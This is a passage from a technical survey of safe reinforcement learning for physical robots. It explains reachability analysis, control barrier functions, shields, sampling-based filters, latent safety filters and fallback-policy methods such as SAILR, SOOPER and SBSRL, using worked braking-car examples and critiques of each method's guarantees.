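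*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc. The discount also makes the values too optimistic, as it does in a safety critic. Suppose a car is sliding out of control, and l goes from 2 to 1 to −1, when the car crashes. The true value of all three states is −1. With γ = 0.7, the discounted recursion gives the first state a value of +0.32, so the car counts as safe two steps before a crash it cannot avoid. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.95. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes, but the contraction factor then also approaches 1, which slows learning.

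A learned value function loses the formal guarantee, because a neural network only approximates V and can get its sign wrong. Even an exact V is correct only for the dynamics and the l used to compute it. If rain halves the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, a controller that starts braking 25 metres from the wall will hit it at 14 metres per second. If the designer leaves a parked lorry out of l, the values near the lorry will be as high as those on an empty road.

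### What a distance teaches before the first failure

Suppose a learner driving a car does not know the car's braking rate and makes two emergency stops, both starting 10 metres from a wall. From 8 metres per second the car stops 6 metres short of the wall, and from 12 metres per second it stops 1 metre short. The undiscounted recursion carries the smallest distance in each run back to the start, so the two starting states get values of 6 and 1. A straight line through these values, plotted against speed, reaches 0 at 12.8 metres per second, which is close to the true limit of 12.6 and was found without hitting the wall.

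If l is a binary signal instead of the distance, equal to 1 in every safe state and −1 after a crash, then the smallest l in both runs is 1. Both starting states therefore get a value of 1, as does every other state the car has visited. The recursion is the same, but the values contain no information about speed until the car crashes.

The estimate of 12.8 is an extrapolation, and it errs on the dangerous side because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A learner that relied on it completely would eventually hit the wall, at up to 2 metres per second. The learner therefore still needs a safety margin, but it can use the distance to estimate where the danger begins.

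### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is at least 0 throughout a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, describe the safety requirement as forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set stays in it. In discrete time, every action has to satisfy

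$$h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) \ge -r\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < r \le 1.$$

The condition stops h from losing more than a fraction r of its value in one step. After n steps, h is at least (1 − r)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter can enforce the condition by choosing, from the actions that satisfy it, the one closest to the policy's output.

This only works if every state in the set has an action that satisfies the condition. Using only the distance to the wall does not guarantee this. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, with a new action every 0.1 seconds, and the filter uses r = 0.55. At 10 metres from the wall, the condition allows the distance to shrink by 55%, or 5.5 metres, in the next step. The car covers only 2 metres per step, so the filter lets it keep its speed, and does the same at 8, 6 and 4 metres. The filter first intervenes at 2 metres,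 where even full braking cannot satisfy the condition.

A valid barrier has to include the stopping distance. With h = d − v²/16, full braking keeps h constant, so some action always satisfies the condition. Reachability produced the same function, and both methods depend on the same knowledge of the brakes. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the field, covers systems with limited actuators separately.

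Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested what happens when the model behind a barrier is wrong. Their policy drove a simulated racing car and had trained only on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The barrier was the car's clearance from the track edge during the best of three emergency manoeuvres: braking straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The filter always assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, but in half of the tests the true value was 0.6. Each entry in the crash columns is out of 60 laps on harder tracks.

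| Filter | Crashes, friction as assumed | Crashes, lower friction | Lap time, friction as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s |
| Permissive (r = 0.55) | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s |
| Cautious (r = 0.08) | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
| Variable r | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |

With the right model, both fixed filters prevented every crash, and extra caution only cost a second per lap. With the wrong model, the guarantee no longer applied and only the extra margin protected the car. (By the 3/n approximation, 60 laps without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 5 percent.)

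The variable filter lowers r when the policy's observations are unfamiliar. It detects unfamiliar observations with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and does so poorly when the input is unlike its training data. Borquez and Fisac point out that the autoencoder cannot detect friction. The filter became more restrictive at sharp corners because their shape was new to the policy, and low friction also mattered most there. On a familiar straight with a patch of ice, the filter would probably stay permissive.

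### Shields from a formal specification

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events rather than a single state, such as the rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". Their method also needs an *abstraction*, a coarse model of how the environment can respond. The abstraction does not need probabilities, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

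From these two inputs a program computes a *shield*, which restricts the learner to safe actions:

1. It combines the rules and the abstraction into a game. In each turn the environment produces any observation the abstraction allows, and then the controller chooses an action.
2. It removes every state that breaks a rule. It then keeps removing states from which the environment could force the game into a removed one.
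3. During learning and afterwards, the shield allows only actions that lead to one of the remaining states, whatever the environment does.

Castellano and colleagues' Barrier Learner works backwards from damage much as step 2 does, but it has to cause the damage first, whereas the shield computes which states are irrecoverable.

One of the examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank loses up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second would add 6 litres and fill a tank at 94 to its limit. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. At that level, closing the valve for three seconds drains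 at most 3 litres and leaves at least 1.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction is correct, the system never breaks a rule, even while it is learning, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that a shield blocks an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the abstraction. The real environment may be much milder, so the shield can block safe actions. For example, a pipe that only ever delivers 1 litre per second could safely fill the tank from 96 litres, but the shield would still block this.

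The shield fails if the abstraction is too optimistic. Suppose the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second. The shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later enough water has flowed in to bring the tank to 102. A worse problem arises before then, because the shield permits every action once the level rises faster than the abstraction allows. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

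A shield can also miss dangers that its rules leave out. In the video game *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine that collects divers and must avoid or destroy various objects. The shield's two rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent never broke either rule, but the shield did nothing to prevent collisions, because neither rule covered them. The shield also took its inputs from the simulator's internal state, whereas the agent saw only the screen.

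A very coarse description of the unsafe states can be enough when those states are easy to avoid. In a driving task, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, which gives it a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so it always had room to turn away. The shielded learner that received no penalty for corrected actions never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

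Later shields account for randomness in the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) computes the probability that each action will lead to a violation of the specification, and allows only actions whose probability is close enough to the lowest available. A shield for the whole system takes a lot of memory, so the method splits the computation into parts, but large applications remain difficult. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where the transition probabilities are uncertain. It proves that if the true probabilities lie within the range the designer specifies, the shield keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen limit and always leaves the agent at least one permitted action.

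### Searching for an escape at every step

Reachability, barrier functions and shields all require someone to compute or design something before the robot starts. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that does this work while the robot is moving. The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to, then samples hundreds of possible action sequences from that state. In the paper's basic example, each sequence ends with the robot at a standstill. If at least one sequence avoids every unsafe state, the filter accepts the action and stores that sequence. Otherwise, the robot follows the sequence stored earlier.

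If the predictions are exact, then once the first action has passed the check, the robot always has an escape available and stays safe indefinitely. The filter also has to predict far enough ahead for the robot to stop, which takes at least 2.5 seconds for the car at 20 metres per second. If it predicted only one second ahead and did not require a standstill, a car 20 metres from the wall would pass the check, because it covers 16 metres in a second of full braking. The car would then need another 9 metres to stop but have only 4 metres left.

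Sampling can miss a safe sequence, so the filter sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. Park and colleagues show that with 757 samples, when the filter intervenes, at most 10 percent of the sequences it could have drawn were safe, except with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. This bound depends on the sampling method, so a poor method could satisfy it and still miss an obvious safe sequence.

They tested the filter on 100 simulated traffic situations at a junction without signals. With three, four and five vehicles, the original controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases. The filter prevented all of them, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, it therefore intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended without a collision.

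### SAVED: demonstrations and a test

The filter of Park and colleagues relies on known dynamics. An earlier paper from the *Recovery RL* group, *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019), tries to do without them. It gives the learner a yes-or-no test for whether a state satisfies the constraints, along with demonstrations that complete the task inefficiently but without breaking any constraint. The task has to start from nearly the same state each time and have a fixed goal.

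SAVED trains five neural networks to predict the dynamics, first on the demonstrations and then on its own experience. At each step it samples many short plans and simulates each one several times with these networks. It keeps a plan only if two conditions hold:

- At least a share β of the simulated runs pass the test at every step.
- Every simulated run ends within a distance α of a state from which the robot has previously completed the task.

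The second condition protects the robot from irrecoverable states just beyond the end of a plan. The robot can explore new places only if its plan leads back to familiar ones. Each success enlarges the familiar region. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the condition, the success rate dropped sharply in the navigation tasks, especially those with obstacles.

In four simulated navigation tasks, with 50 or 100 demonstrations each, SAVED never broke a constraint. It then learned to tie a surgical knot on a real da Vinci robot, starting from 100 demonstrations. The constraint was to stay within a 1-centimetre tube around the demonstrated path. Over 75 percent of the first 50 attempts succeeded, with occasional violations, and training took about an hour. Afterwards the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The arm that learned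 needed about 22 steps instead of 34.

Learning on real hardware with so few failures is a strong result, but Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work because the theory they build on assumes known dynamics. A prediction error can make a dangerous plan pass the test in every simulated run. The tolerance α can also make dangerous states count as familiar. In the navigation tasks it was 3, measured across positions and velocities together. If the braking car used that tolerance, a successful stop from 12 metres per second would make almost 15 metres per second count as familiar at the same distance. At that speed, the car needs 14 metres to stop but has only 10. The knot-tying experiment used β = 0.8, which accepts a plan even if one in five simulated runs leaves the tube.

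### Describing failure to a robot that sees images

A test for failure is easy to write when the failure is hitting a wall and the robot knows its position, but much harder when the failure is a toppled vase and the input is a camera image. Recent methods use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the *latent*, and predicts how each action will change it. A *latent safety filter* uses the latent to judge whether actions are safe, often with a value function learned from the discounted reachability recursion.

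The function l then has to come from labelled recordings. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) train it as a classifier that separates safe from failed observations. For a simulated robot arm that places a globe on a shelf next to a vase, they used 3,000 recorded attempts, 1,286 of which were failures. For a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, they collected 350 successes and 150 failures by remote control. Labelling unsafe states for this robot therefore required real failures, though here they were harmless. The classifier also outputs a score rather than a measured distance, so its output need not decrease steadily as danger approaches.

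In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) instead label actions by their outcome. Their simulated robot is a ball that the controller pushes through a maze. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or while it brakes afterwards. These labels include states from which braking can no longer prevent contact, so the filter does not have to infer those states from a list of collisions.

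### Measuring how much a filter refuses

A filter can avoid every failure by refusing every action, so its designer also needs to know how many safe actions it refuses. It refuses some of them because the encoder gives a safe situation and an unsafe one the same latent, so the filter has to treat them alike.

To measure this effect, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe examples that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe example. If a filter makes one decision per cell and rejects every unsafe example, it must also reject these safe ones, so the overlap is its lowest possible rejection rate for safe examples on that data.

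Three designs, compared using the same planner, differ in which part of the system learns from the safety labels. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold of each filter, using held-out unsafe actions to limit how often the filter accepts a new unsafe action. With 598 held-out actions and a permitted error of 2 percent, the threshold is the 11th-lowest danger score among them.

| What learns from the labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, if caused by the block | Goals reached |
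|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded the block, although it was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter got both scenes right in 86 percent of pairs.

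The 2 percent limit still held for all three designs, within sampling error. The limit applies to all unsafe actions together, and most of those involved walls, which the filter can infer from the ball's position. A filter can therefore meet its statistical guarantee and still accept 15 percent of the dangerous actions that one obstacle causes. The guarantee also covers only the random actions in the recordings, not those a planner would propose.

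Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a contact. The separate encoder cut that to 7 percent. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on cell size, and with half as many cells, the separate encoder's overlap rises to 52–54 percent.

### Adapting when predictions turn out wrong

A world model's predictions can also be wrong, and the filter's value function then inherits the errors. Cao and Bansal use the fact that the robot soon finds out. At each step their method compares the latent that the world model predicted with the one it infers from the new observation. The size of recent errors determines a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction ẑ:

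$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert \,\le\, \min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

If this value is at or below a threshold, a safety policy takes over. The radius starts at its maximum, q_max, because the filter has no errors to learn from yet. The filter then adjusts the share of errors that it allows to exceed the radius. With the paper's settings, each error outside the radius lowers this share by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each error inside raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five is outside the radius.

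The first test used a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. With the rival filters, the car crashed. One of them, UNISafe, treats a situation as dangerous when several prediction networks disagree. All the networks had trained without the slippery zone, so they agreed on wrong predictions.

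The tests on the real arm consisted of 480 runs, with 20 failed and 20 successful throws replayed under each combination of three conditions and four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failed throws as the new method. When someone jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe also rescued many failed throws, because its networks detected that the movement was unusual. In closed-loop simulations with a changed world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task.

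Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings, the bound is 47 percent of the steps in a 100-step episode, and it holds with at least 95 percent probability. The theorem assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration data, which may not be true once the filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal do not claim a formal safety guarantee, and their bound does not provide one, because a robot can fail in a single step where the error exceeds the radius.

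## Methods that start with a safe policy

A designer who cannot describe every way a robot might fail may still have a controller that avoids failure. For example, programming a car to brake in a straight line is far easier than listing every situation that leads to a crash. The methods in this group use such a controller as a fallback policy, and most let the learner act only while the fallback could still take over safely. They all need information beyond the controller itself, often including a description of failure.

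### Switching while a rescue is still possible

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall and needs 25 metres to stop. It chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, and its fallback policy is full braking. If the car is 28 metres away and holds its speed for one more step, it will have 26 metres left, so the fallback can still stop it in time. At 26 metres, the same step would leave only 24 metres, which is too little to stop. The fallback therefore has to take over at 26 metres, while the car can still stop.

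Let F be the set of states from which the fallback policy keeps the system safe. The learner's action goes ahead only if the next state is certain to lie in F; otherwise the fallback acts. A system that starts in F then stays there however badly the learner behaves, because the fallback's own actions keep it in F by definition. Barrier functions enforce a similar condition, but the designer has to derive them from a description of the unsafe states.

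### Why a safe policy is not enough

The check depends on where an action leads, which the learner may not know if it has never tried that action. If the designer supplies only a fallback that is safe from the starting position, any other action could be fatal, just as it could for a learner with only a failure signal. The learner can be certain of staying safe only by following the fallback forever, which produces no data about other actions.

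Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) state in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, because a slight change in the policy can drastically change the behaviour of a discontinuous system. They therefore assume that the dynamics are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a change of size x in the state or action changes the next state by at most L times x, for some constant L.

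Suppose the fallback's steering angle would leave a car 0.6 metres from the edge of its lane, and the designer assumes that each extra degree of steering shifts the car by at most 0.1 metres. If that limit is correct and the fallback can recover from anywhere in the lane, the learner can safely try angles up to 6 degrees away. It can then use what it observes to learn more about angles slightly further out. But if the true figure is 0.2 metres per degree, a first trial at 6 degrees could put the car 0.6 metres outside the lane.

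### Enlarging a safe region

Berkenkamp and colleagues begin with a policy that is safe only in a small region around a goal state, such as a pendulum balancing upright. They want to enlarge the policy's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it brings the system to the goal.

They check a region with a *Lyapunov function* v, which is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers v from every state in the region where v is at most c, a system that starts in that region stays there and eventually reaches the goal.

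The learner has a rough model of the dynamics, perhaps from physics, and learns the model's error with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical method that predicts a value at every point along with a standard deviation, which is small near existing data. From these the learner computes u(s, a), an upper bound on the height of the next state. The check covers a grid of states, and each grid point must satisfy

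$$u(s,a) < v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,$$

where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L_Δv combines the Lipschitz constants. The last term covers the states between grid points.

Suppose a grid point has height 1, the model predicts a next height of 0.8, and L_Δv τ is 0.05. The point passes the check if its highest possible next height is below 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the prediction could be off by 0.3, the next height could be 1.1, and the point fails. When more data reduce the possible error to 0.1, the next height is at most 0.9, and the point passes. The region grows to height c when all grid points up to that height pass. The learner collects data by trying informative actions whose results will stay inside the current region.

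In simulation, this method improved a neural-network policy for an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the state dimension, as in reachability analysis.

### Planning a way back

A method can avoid checking a whole region in advance if it plans a way back to safety at every step. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) does this with *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again. The designer supplies a fallback controller and a region where that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The paper's example is a fallback controller that holds a slow car near the centre of its lane.

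The system may leave this region to explore, but it must always have a plan that returns it there. The plan must keep the system within the safety limits along the way for every outcome that is plausible under the model. If the controller later finds no new plan, it can finish the old one and switch to the fallback.

Long return trips are hard to certify because prediction errors compound. At each step, Koller and colleagues enclose all plausible states in an ellipsoid. In one dimension, with a simple linear model that passes earlier errors on unchanged, the half-width w of this set grows as

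$$w_{t+1} = (1 + L_g)\,w_t + e,$$

where e is the new prediction error at each step and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the unknown part of the dynamics. With e = 5 cm and L_g = 0.2, the half-width is 5 cm after one step, 11 cm after two and 1.3 metres after ten. A car with 1 metre of clearance on each side could not certify a ten-step return, even if the real car would make it easily. It has to collect data closer to home first, which makes e smaller.

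This method also assumes a known limit on how complex the model's error can be. The designer has to find the safe region and its controller, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for general systems. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum.

### Treating a rescue as the end of the episode

A fallback can keep the learner safe during training without teaching it to be safe on its own. Wagener's SAILR algorithm addresses this by training a final policy that is meant to work without the fallback.

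For each proposed action, SAILR estimates how much the action would raise the probability of failure compared with the fallback's choice, assuming the fallback acts from then on. If the increase exceeds a threshold η, the fallback takes over, and SAILR records the intervention in the training data as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to avoid interventions because of this penalty, so it doesn't need a multiplier like λ.

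Unlike the check in Conservative Safety Critics, SAILR does not block an action for risk that already exists in the state, because it checks only the increase in risk. But small increases can add up. With η = 0.001, 100 actions just under the threshold could add 10 percentage points to the probability of failure.

SAILR needs to know which states are unsafe, although its cost is just a failure signal. The fallback only has to be safe from the starting state, not from everywhere. If the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best possible return on the modified task, the final policy satisfies

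$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\text{int}} + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\mu} + \varepsilon.$$

Here V is the expected return, V̄ is the discounted probability of failure, μ is the fallback, and P_int is the probability that SAILR would interrupt the comparison policy π\*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. If SAILR would interrupt the best policy in 1 percent of episodes, the first bound allows a loss of 2. If it would interrupt that policy in half of them, the bound allows a loss of 100 and so guarantees nothing.

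The second bound is hard to use because the same ε measures both return and risk. It guarantees that the final policy adds at most 3 percentage points to the fallback's failure probability only if the learner comes within 0.03 of the best return, on a scale that reaches 100. Deep reinforcement learning rarely guarantees this degree of accuracy. Still, Wagener found that in simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard methods.

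### An emergency stop that always works

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fallback policy with an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere. Its method, MASE, predicts the immediate safety cost of each action and adds a margin Γ that covers the prediction error with high probability. The agent may take an action only if the total is within the limit. If the limit is 0.3, an action with a predicted cost of 0.2 is forbidden while Γ is 0.15 but allowed once more data reduce Γ to 0.05.

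The agent uses the emergency stop when no action passes the safety check. The action that led there receives a penalty of −c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin of uncertainty among the available actions. With c = 1, the penalty is −2 when Γ is 0.5 and −20 when Γ is 0.05. The penalty is smaller when uncertainty is greater because the stop may be a false alarm, which should not permanently discourage the agent from taking that action. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its predictions improve.

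Wachi and colleagues report no safety violations during training in a grid world or in the Safety Gym benchmark. But the emergency stop removes the hardest part of the problem, because an agent that can always return to the start is never in an irrecoverable state. The emergency stop would have to save even the car that is 10 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, which no brakes could stop in time. Wachi and colleagues consider it natural to assume an emergency stop where people can step in, but recognise that human intervention can be too expensive in a hazardous environment.

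### SOOPER's four assumptions

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that MASE's emergency stop can effectively "stop time" in any state. They also note that the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues relies on manually resetting the system at every time step, and that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions dying out, with no conditions that ensure they do. Their own algorithm, SOOPER, uses a fallback policy together with a learned model of the dynamics. Its theory rests on four assumptions:

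| Assumption | What it would mean for a small racing car |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed | Bumps and slips average out and do not depend on one another |
| Dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants | A small change in position or steering has a small effect, and the designer knows how small |
| The unknown dynamics have limited complexity, with a known bound | Measurements at some speeds say something about nearby speeds |
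| The fallback policy meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible before training | It drives safely whether the tyres grip well or badly, within the range considered |

The fourth assumption also requires that, in every state, the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. The fallback may still be slow. Wendl and colleagues use this requirement to show that the learner can eventually reach the best policy.

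### The pessimistic cost estimate

Before each action, SOOPER estimates the total cost if the learner takes that action and the fallback acts from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

The expectation uses the learned model's average prediction. The term σ measures the model's uncertainty about each step, and λ converts that uncertainty into extra cost. This avoids an intractable search for the worst plausible model.

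The theorem specifies how large λ must be:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}.$$

C̄ is an upper bound on the cost per step, d_S is the number of state dimensions, β scales the model's confidence intervals, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the disturbances. With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, four dimensions, β = 1 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 2,970. If the model's uncertainty were 0.001 at every step, the penalty would add almost 300 to the estimate. Keeping the penalty below a failure limit of 0.03 would require an uncertainty of around one ten-millionth, so the learner would almost never get to act.

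In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues vary λ directly and measure uncertainty by disagreement among several neural networks. On one task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole, raising λ made the algorithm keep to the cost limit more reliably but reduced its reward. The practical algorithm's safety therefore has to be tested by experiment, as with Conservative Safety Critics.

### One switching decision

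SOOPER adds the estimate to the discounted cost so far in the episode, c_{<t}. The learner acts if

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where d is the cost limit. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Suppose a car has a cost limit of 5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and has accumulated a cost of 3 by step 20. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818, a future cost of 1 counts as 0.818 toward the limit.

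| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Φ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide of an obstacle | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.72 | Learner |
| Pass close to it | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.29 | Fallback |
| Pass close to it, after more training | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.80 | Learner |

Training doesn't change the cost of the close pass, but it reduces the model's uncertainty about the pass. The set of permitted behaviour can therefore grow while the limit stays the same.

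Theorem 1 guarantees that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every training episode. The proof requires that once the fallback takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. But the rule stated in the theorem repeats the test at each step, which could return control to the learner, so an implementation has to prevent this to match the proof.

### What changes when the cost is a failure signal

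When costs recur, SOOPER can respond to costs already incurred as well as those it predicts. If the car brushes several obstacles, c_{<t} rises and the rule becomes stricter. If a failure ends the episode, c_{<t} is 0 until that failure, so all the protection has to come from the prediction Q.

Discounting also relaxes the rule as the episode goes on. With a failure limit of 0.03 and γ = 0.99, Q must be below 0.03 at the first step. At step 300, where γ^t is about 0.049, any Q below 0.61 passes. From step 349 onwards, even a certain, immediate failure would pass unless the uncertainty penalty raised Q above 1. The theorem still holds because it limits only the discounted cost. Limiting the actual probability of failure would require removing the discount from the rule and changing the proof.

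A failure signal also violates the second assumption. Suppose the cost is 0 when a robot leans at one angle and 1 when it leans slightly further. If the two angles are a thousandth of a degree apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 1,000 per degree. Closer angles require a larger constant, so no finite constant works.

This may not invalidate the safety proof. The formula for λ uses the largest possible cost, not the cost's Lipschitz constant, and random disturbances smooth out the expected cost even when the cost jumps. But the main proof assumes that the learner knows the cost function, and therefore which states are failures. Wendl and colleagues extend the theory to unknown costs by assuming that the cost function has limited complexity in the same sense as the dynamics. With the usual smooth kernels, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 does not satisfy this assumption.

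The paper's own experiments also use costs that the theorem does not cover. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for each kind of hazard the robot encounters in a step. For the racing car, the cost jumps when the car touches an obstacle or leaves the track. The good results show that the algorithm can still work with such costs.

### Learning to need the fallback less

SOOPER trains its policy in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback would take over in reality, as in SAILR. The final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would still earn, instead of SAILR's fixed −1.

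Suppose the fallback would earn at least 40 from some state. In SOOPER, the learner benefits from staying in control only if it can earn more than 40. With a fixed penalty of −1, it would do better to stay in control on any route worth more than −1, however slow. SAILR's penalty makes sense because the final policy has to work without the fallback.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without the bonus, it might never gather the data needed to certify a better route. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, is at most proportional to Γ^{7/2}√N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The bound guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks to 0 only if Γ grows slowly enough, as it does for very smooth dynamics.

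Wendl and colleagues also tested the method without ending the simulated episodes. Costs stayed high in both tasks because the learner received no feedback about triggering the fallback.

### SOOPER's results

The main comparison tested SOOPER against SAILR and two standard constrained methods on five simulated tasks from three sources. In each task, all the methods started from the same fallback policy, which had been trained under different physics, such as a pole of a different length. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the limit.

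Each cost figure is an average over 128 episodes, and the experiment used five training runs per method. Some episodes may have exceeded the limit even where the average was within it.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled racing car on real hardware. The car chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training, it earned roughly twice as much reward as its fallback policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit in all five runs. The cost of touching a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle collision uses up little of the limit. The experiment is strong evidence that a real robot can improve on its fallback while keeping costs low, but weaker evidence that it can avoid a single event that would destroy it.

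### Testing a policy on many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as SOOPER are often too cautious and need careful tuning of their exploration bonuses. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite set of possible models of the dynamics and looks for a policy that meets the cost limit in all of them. As data arrive, it adjusts the models to stay within the range the data allow. If at least one model is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality.

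SBSRL establishes safety before each episode starts and has no monitor or fallback that takes over if something unexpected happens during the episode. It needs prior knowledge that guarantees at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every initially plausible model. Without such knowledge, Vignola and colleagues write, safety is generally an ill-posed goal because no policy can be certified.

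SBSRL makes the agent explore by requiring each policy to visit states whose uncertainty adds up to at least a minimum amount. A policy optimized only for reward often meets this requirement anyway. Once no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn and training stops.

SOOPER's safety theorem suits a failure signal in two ways. It requires the cost to be bounded but doesn't require it to be Lipschitz continuous. It also limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, which is the probability of failure if a failure counts once. However, the learner has to evaluate the cost inside its sampled models, so it must be able to recognize a failure.

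The number of models that the theorem requires is enormous:

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}.$$

Here δ is the permitted probability that no model is close enough, d_x is the number of state dimensions, and B bounds the complexity of the unknown dynamics. The term φ grows as the models must match reality more closely. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2, four dimensions require about 66,000 models, and 45 dimensions, the size of the observation in the paper's racing-car experiment, require about 2 × 10⁴⁹. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

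In two simulated tasks with Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On a real racing car, over three runs, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that relied on an average estimate had higher costs. These results support the method's central idea that a policy should be safe under many plausible models, not just the most likely one.

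### Where the safe policy comes from

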